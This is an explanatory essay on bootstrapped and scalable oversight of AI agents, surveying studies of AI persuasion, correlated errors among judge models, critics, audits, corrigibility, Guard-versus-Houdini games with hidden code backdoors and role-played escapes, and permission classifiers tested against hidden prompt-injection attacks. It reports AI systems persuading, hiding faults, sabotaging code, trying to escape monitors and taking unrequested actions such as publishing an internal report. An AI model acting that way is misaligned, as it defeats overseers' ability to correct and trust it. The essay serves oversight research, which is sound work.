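Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint that has since been revised. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results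 with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. After about eight hours of coaching, which included seeing what the AI would have said in their place, 43 of the debaters tried again and still shifted opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI systems.

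The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

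In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These participants were not looking for faults, and policy questions can seldom be settled by running a program, so we can't infer from the figures how often an engineer would approve a bad database change. But the figures show that a large volume of claims can persuade a reader who can't tell which ones are true. An overseer could limit the length of each reply and take her time reading it, though the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters who had trained against it.

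The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This decline is little help to an overseer who enters her rating within the hour, because the agent may have learned from her rating long before she changes her mind.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

An assistant that doesn't tend to flatter can still be wrong, and unchecked errors add up quickly. If each judgment has a 1% chance of being wrong, the 13 judgments behind the database verdict contain at least one error about 12% of the time. A tree with ten consultations per judgment and three levels below the top has 1,111 judgments and almost always contains an error.

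The overseer could put each question to three copies of the agent and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. But the copies have the same weights and learned from the same data. Suppose a fifth of each copy's errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong. These make up 0.2% of all questions, and no number of votes reduces that share.

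| How the overseer gets each judgment | Error per judgment | Chance of an error in 13 judgments | In 1,111 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 12% | Over 99.99% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 0.4% | 28% |
| Majority of three, a fifth of errors shared | 0.22% | 2.8% | 91% |
| Unlimited votes, a fifth of errors shared | 0.2% | 2.6% | 89% |

The engineer may still catch an error before it affects her verdict, but if she checks by asking the same copies more questions, they may all confirm the error.

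### How many opinions a panel contains

Using different models should reduce shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority label of 100 people as correct.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine misjudged 51 of the pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all misjudge fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right in 90.9% of cases.

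A standard formula converts *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an endless supply of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

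The most capable models seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the correct choice was known. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In a wider comparison of top models, models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company.

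Earlier studies had found the same trend. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

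Researchers don't yet know why this happens. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of it. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common reinforcement learning method, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

If the trend continues, independent advice will be harder to get in later rounds of bootstrapped oversight. Each round is supposed to produce a more capable agent, and the other models capable enough to check its work may fail on the same questions it does.

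### Judges that favour models like themselves

Shared mistakes also bias a judge's scores. If a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer correct. Earlier research found that language models favour their own outputs, and the makers of some public rankings tried to avoid this by not ranking the judge.

Goel and colleagues showed that this isn't enough. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

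Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same developer, and underrated stronger models. When a stronger model correctly answers a question that the judge would get wrong, the judge marks the answer as wrong.

This is awkward for bootstrapped oversight because the next agent is supposed to be slightly better than the assistant that helps judge it. On questions where the new agent has improved, the old assistant may advise the overseer to reject correct answers. She can ask both agents for their reasons, which the judges in these experiments didn't have to give, but she then has to decide whose are better.

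### Mixing models and adding critics

Judges' errors are less correlated when a panel mixes strong and weak models than when it uses only strong ones. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between top models and smaller, openly available ones. Their panel of six top models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8.

More independence didn't always make the vote more accurate. On the first set of questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set, which the top models found harder, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%. An overseer would need some cases with trustworthy answers to know which panel to use.

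Better ways of counting the votes add little. Kohli weighted judges by their accuracy and also tried a more elaborate statistical method. Even when using the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

The designers could instead reward one model for finding faults in another's work. An adversarial critic is rewarded for pointing out flattery that the agent would leave in, but it may miss mistakes that it shares with the agent. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the critic catches 80% of its errors, the remaining error rate is 0.2%. If the critic shares half of those errors and so never catches them, but catches 80% of the rest, the rate is 0.6%. A critic rewarded for convincing the overseer may also learn to make weak objections sound serious. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate critics are in practice.

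### Audits that don't depend on the agent

Random audits by the engineer can add judgment from outside the models. Suppose a shared mistake affects 0.2% of the agent's proposals. She would need about 1,500 audits for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and she audits 1% of them, that would take about 15 days.

The engineer also has to recognise the mistake. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, hurried readers approved about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. If she caught only a third of the bad proposals she audited, she would need about 4,500 audits, or 45 days. She might catch even fewer if she consults the agent and it repeats the mistake.

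It would therefore make sense to set aside some audits for slower review, in which several people check the proposal with their own tests and without the agent's help. Wen and colleagues could measure their judges' errors because they could compare the judges' answers with better ones. For the reading questions, the better answers came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small trusted set of examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share.

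Slow audits would also show how the agent's advice affects the engineer. If she approves far more bad proposals with its help than the reviewers do without it, the advice is misleading her, whatever the reason. But slow audits take a lot of time, and they don't work for proposals that people can't judge at all without the agent.

### Can the agent help to correct itself?

Christiano also hopes the agent will help people correct it. Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it helps people find and fix its faults and doesn't resist being changed. Such an agent doesn't have to be perfect at first. If it mostly wants the engineer to be well informed, it will tell her about its remaining tendency to flatter, because she would want to know. She can then correct this in the next round of training, and the next agent should be more helpful still. This is why he pictures good behaviour as the centre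 of a wide crater.

A small model with made-up figures shows what the argument requires. Let *s* be the percentage of known faults that the agent hides from the engineer. Each round of training adds 1 point to *s* by accident. With a completely open agent's help she could remove half of *s* in each round, but she removes less as *s* grows, and nothing once *s* reaches 20. The next agent's value is

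s′ = s + 1 − 0.5s(1 − s/20)

An agent that starts by hiding 5% of faults hides about 4.1% in the next round and eventually settles near 2.3%. An agent that starts at 18% hides slightly more in each round and never recovers. The boundary between these outcomes is at about 17.7%. Christiano's claim amounts to the view that the safe region below this boundary is wide and that designers can start inside it. Nobody has measured the boundary for a real system, and an agent above it would be an unreliable source on which side it is on.

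Christiano names two main ways this kind of supervision could fail. The overseer's assisted judgments may not be good enough, or the agent may earn high ratings only so that it can pursue some other aim later. Such an agent could seem corrigible in every audit. He thinks that if this problem arises, researchers have a better than even chance of being able to study it in the laboratory first.

A critic asked Christiano why an AI adviser trained on ordinary plans should recognise the danger in a very unfamiliar one. He answered that the planner and the adviser can be two parts of the same model, trained on the same data, so whatever allows the model to devise the unfamiliar plan should also help it judge the plan.

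This would help the adviser keep up with the planner, but it would tend to give them the same blind spots. Corrigibility doesn't solve that problem, because an agent can't report a mistake it is unaware of. So the engineer would still want some advice from a model that other people trained on different data, even if that model understood the plan less well.

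## What experiments on AI-assisted judgment have measured

To decide whether to trust her own reading, her agent's advice or a second model, the engineer needs to know how often each is right. Researchers have measured this for coding agents, fact-checking and several games. Most experiments give the judge only one layer of help, so they test a single step of Christiano's recursion.

### People approving actions on their own

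Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a model that checks each proposed action and can block it.

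The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a tired human reviewer is a poor backup for a model because the reviewer tends to miss the same things.

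The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This complicates Farquhar and colleagues' advice to keep each step small enough to judge, because smaller steps mean more requests, and people stop reading them.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of that difference may be because plans more often differ from what the user wanted.

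Anthropic was testing its own product, and its testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. An engineer who spends an hour on one proposal should do much better than these testers did. The announcement also omits the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

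Outside testing of the classifier produced similar results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose between manual approval and the classifier themselves, and a model graded the harm.

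### Whether a person with help does better than the model alone

In these tests, either a person or a model made the decision, but in bootstrapped oversight the person decides with the model's help, as in the work on critiques by Saunders and colleagues. OpenAI later built CriticGPT (2024) to find faults in AI output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. If that were always true, the overseer would not improve on her assistant's verdict.

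Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for an arrangement in which a human rater does add something to an AI's judgment. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. Careful human raters had already established the right answers. An AI rater searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of the AI's confidence.

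Overall, the AI was right more often than people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore let people decide those sentences and left the rest to the AI.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One unassisted person | 75.1% |
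| Majority vote of unassisted people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with unassisted people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The AI, with assisted people deciding the uncertain cases | 91.3% |

The team's error rate was nearly 30% lower than the model's. Much of the benefit came from sending people the right cases, but the method can't correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no person decided.

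Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each on the sentences where the AI was uncertain, and found that only one form of help significantly improved accuracy. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unassisted individuals.

Quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. People who saw two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, did about as well as people who got no help. This is a reason for the engineer to ask which line of code fetches the customer's address before asking whether the change is safe.

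The benefit of assistance didn't last. In a later round, practised raters working alone reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone.

Practice, rather than assistance, may explain part of the gain to 91.3%. People from earlier rounds could take part in the assisted round, so some of them had already practised. In the later round, when assistance had stopped helping, combining people with the AI gave 90.3%, though the rounds aren't directly comparable because they collected different numbers of ratings per sentence.

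### Following advice without noticing

The engineer often has to choose between reasonable options, whereas fact-checking has right answers. Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin studied this kind of choice in an experiment reported in October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts with experience inferring causes from data used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity.

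For each decision, the researchers had picked one of two reasonable options at random and told the agent to argue for it. They also told the agent not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts didn't know the agent had been told which option to argue for. They chose that option 86% of the time, when they would have chosen it about 50% of the time if the agent's advice had made no difference.

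Analysts who had stated a preference before they heard the agent's argument switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. After the task, 77% gave at least one of the agent's arguments as a reason for their choices, but only 15% said explicitly that the arguments came from an AI system.

TecnoAndroid, in *Studio Anthropic*, points out that all the options were defensible, so accepting a good argument for one of them wasn't a mistake. The effect on the final recommendation was also weaker, and it fell short of the usual threshold for significance in the main statistical analysis. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% otherwise.

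Even so, an overseer who writes down her own view before consulting the agent is only partly protected, because she may later be unable to tell which of her reasons came from the agent.

Bad advice can also make people answer when they should admit they don't know. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say "I don't know". When an AI system offered deliberately wrong suggestions, people gave more answers, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

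The researchers created the wrong suggestions, so the experiments don't show how often a real assistant would mislead people. The results still matter for an overseer who relies on giving low ratings to whatever she can't confirm, because advice may make her feel she has confirmed something she hasn't.

### When the agent is more capable than its judge

Bootstrapped oversight also has to work when the agent is more capable than the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied weaker language models as judges of stronger ones. They found that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate, but that the approach fails under some conditions.

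Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome depends on the capability of each side. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", who tries to catch or stop bad behaviour, and a "Houdini", who tries to get past the Guard. Language models played both roles. The researchers gave each model a separate Elo score in each role, using the rating system from chess. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

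p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues also measured each model's general ability, as distinct from its skill at a particular game, using its Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They expected skill at a game to follow general ability in three stages. A model too weak to understand the game gains nothing from being slightly better. Above some level, its skill rises linearly with general ability. Once it plays perfectly, more ability makes no difference. Tests with a simple counting game confirmed this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

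They then tested four games meant to resemble oversight:

| Game | What the Guard does | What happens as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after hearing two debaters | The judge improves and the debaters stay about level |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden sabotage in a program | Both sides improve, the saboteur faster |
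| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | The monitor improves and the AI stays about level |

Debate looks the most promising, since better judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge, though neither side improved much on one of the four sets of questions. The sabotage result looks worse. More capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one, so their advantage might level off once almost all the backdoors work.

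### How many steps to take

In the same paper, Engels and colleagues studied nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This is close to the training loop in bootstrapped oversight, except that every overseer is a model. Each step here has a probability of success, rather than being either possible or impossible as in the condition on step size given earlier.

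Dividing the gap in ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini into *n* equal steps makes each step safer, because each Guard faces a smaller difference in ability. But more steps also add chances to fail, since the Guard has to win every time and the overall chance of success is the product of *n* probabilities.

For example, suppose the total gap is 400 points of general Elo, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Let *s* be the Guard's advantage in game Elo when both sides are equally capable. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is then

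[1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − s)/400))]^n

The table uses this formula with four illustrative values of *s*.

| Guard's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 200 points | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

If the Guard has no advantage, crossing the whole gap in a single step works best, though it still usually fails. With an advantage, two steps work best here, but only slightly better than one. Small steps help much more over a large gap. If the gap is 2,000 points and the Guard's advantage is 800, one step succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, while 11 steps succeed about 73% of the time. The best number of steps varies by case, and Engels and colleagues searched for it separately in each one, trying up to 20.

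For the games they had measured, they calculated these success rates for nested oversight across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the final model gets stronger, and even the highest rate is far too low for a system that could do serious damage.

The experiments measured only one level of oversight and never ran a chain of models, so the results for several levels come from the formula. Those results may be too pessimistic about ordinary training, because every Houdini had instructions to defeat its Guard, and one defeat counts as failure of the whole chain. An agent that is merely careless would be easier to oversee. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that a model becomes a trustworthy Guard as soon as the previous Guard has beaten it.

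### Whether extra levels of criticism help

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied misleading answers, had people judge at several levels of critique. Their paper, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tests whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and whether the pattern continues at higher levels. The engineer is in a similar position when she asks the agent what is wrong with its own objection.

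The 32 participants had university degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. One person answered a multiple-choice question and explained her reasoning. Another read two such answers, criticised them and gave his own answer. A third also read two critiques, criticised those and gave an answer. On two of the five tasks, the researchers added one more level of critique. Each task had 64 questions, and participants had up to 20 minutes per question.

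| Task | Answering alone | After two answers | After two critiques | After two critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | not tested |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | not tested |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | not tested |

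Accuracy rose at every level, and people generally became more confident without needing more time. But later judges also had more people's work to draw on. Someone who reads two answers and two critiques is the fifth person to work on the question, so Wen, Lou and colleagues compared that judge with a majority vote of five people who had each answered alone. In mathematics, the vote was right 81.8% of the time and the judge 90.6%. In visual puzzles, the figures were 78.1% and 79.7%, a difference of one question out of 64. Critiques seem to improve accuracy beyond what the extra work alone would, but the size of the improvement varies a lot.

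The results fit Christiano's hope that careful people remove more errors than they add, at least for three levels of multiple-choice questions. He needs this to hold when an AI system writes the answers and critiques, and the results were less encouraging in that case. The same people judged harder questions, with answers and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion.

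| Task and model | Person alone | With the AI's answers | With its critiques | With its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the AI's answers. A first round of critiques raised accuracy by 1.6 to 7.8 points, and the next level lowered it in all three cases. The drops were one, three and two questions out of 64, so they may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the steady improvement seen when people judged one another.

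One likely reason is that the models weren't good at criticising critiques. In mathematics, the larger model's accuracy was 63.3% when it answered, 61.7% after it criticised answers and 64.1% after it criticised critiques, so its later comments may have given people little new information. Models have improved greatly since then, and a newer one might write critiques of critiques that are worth reading.

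This is the most direct test of recursive judgment in this group of studies. But it did not use the judgments as rewards to train the models, so the models had no chance to learn which critiques people find convincing.

### Keeping violations below a chosen rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, develop an alternative to improving each verdict. Their method makes the agent more cautious whenever its overseers have recently let something bad through. It works while the agent is in use and doesn't retrain it.

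At each step, the agent has several possible actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing or asking a person. It gives each action *a* a score U(*a*) for how useful it seems. A group of weaker overseers, which can be small models or simple rules, also score the actions. The method adds up how far their scores for *a* differ from their scores for the default. This total is a penalty, D(*a*), and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

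U(*a*) − λD(*a*)

where λ (lambda) sets the level of caution.

For example, moving the customers' addresses might have a usefulness score of 1 and a penalty of 2, while asking the engineer has a score of 0 and no penalty. If λ is 0.4, moving the addresses gets 0.2 and the agent goes ahead. If λ is 0.6, moving them gets −0.2 and the agent asks. The overseers don't have to agree about what the agent should do or understand its whole plan. But the penalty counts differences in both directions, so an action they consider much better than the default also becomes less likely.

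After every action, the system learns whether it caused a violation and adjusts its caution:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α (alpha) is the violation rate the designers will accept, and η (eta) sets the size of each adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to offset one violation, which keeps the long-run violation rate at or below one in 20.

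A general theorem about this kind of adjustment guarantees the method's long-run rate, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The main assumption is that the system is "eventually safe", meaning that enough caution would bring violations down to an acceptable level. Overman and Bayati prove that, under mild conditions, the agent always chooses the default once λ is high enough, so the designers need a default that is safe.

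The violation rate can be higher at first, while λ is still rising. Suppose λ starts at 0, and violations stop whenever it reaches 10. With the same adjustments, there could be about 101 more violations than the 5% target allows. The rate could then be 15% over the first 1,000 actions, but only 6% over 10,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In this version, weaker overseers had to restrain a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. They also tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that track unethical behaviour. In both tests, the violation rate closely matched the chosen target.

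These experiments test one level of oversight by several judges who don't consult each other. The method also requires that every violation be detected after the action, which is hard in the cases that matter most for bootstrapped oversight. If the agent's change has a flaw that nobody notices, the system records the action as safe and becomes slightly less cautious. Limiting how often violations happen also doesn't limit how severe each one is.

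### What laboratories use

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that research has made progress in limited settings, but that there is no documented case of frontier AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether this second claim is right depends on what counts as a scalable oversight protocol.

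AI systems supervise other AI systems' actions in commercial products. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Code's auto mode as the first deployed permission system for AI coding agents. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026, and it is also the default for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier stopped an internal agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload had failed, and in another case blocked commands that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

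OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tested it with attacks hidden in the material that an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but those models were already very resistant. Even without the classifier, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

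These systems resemble the part of Christiano's two-program procedure in which program B checks program A's proposal, but they leave out most of what makes the procedure recursive. In auto mode, the classifier usually replaces the human reviewer rather than helping her reach a verdict. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. Anthropic doesn't describe giving the user further agents to search for faults when she decides, or using her decisions to train a better adviser. So Bodkin and colleagues' claim is too broad if it covers any AI supervision of AI, but auto mode doesn't contradict it if they mean debate, amplification or recursive rating.

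Staff at the laboratories may already be consulting models informally. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, posting as "roon", who says there is "really no choice but to ask another astra" (OpenAI's GPT-6 model) to read the first one's output. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, says he barely looks at raw code anymore. These are individual remarks, but they describe an overseer who depends on one copy of a model to understand a second copy's work. In bootstrapped oversight, the overseer would also rate the second copy's answers, at least some of the time.

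Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much research their models do and how often people have to intervene. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these figures don't measure whether the staff understand the work. They propose that independent auditors pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people couldn't explain it, they would have to stop developing it until they could. Laboratories could use the same test to find out how much an overseer understands without her agent's help.
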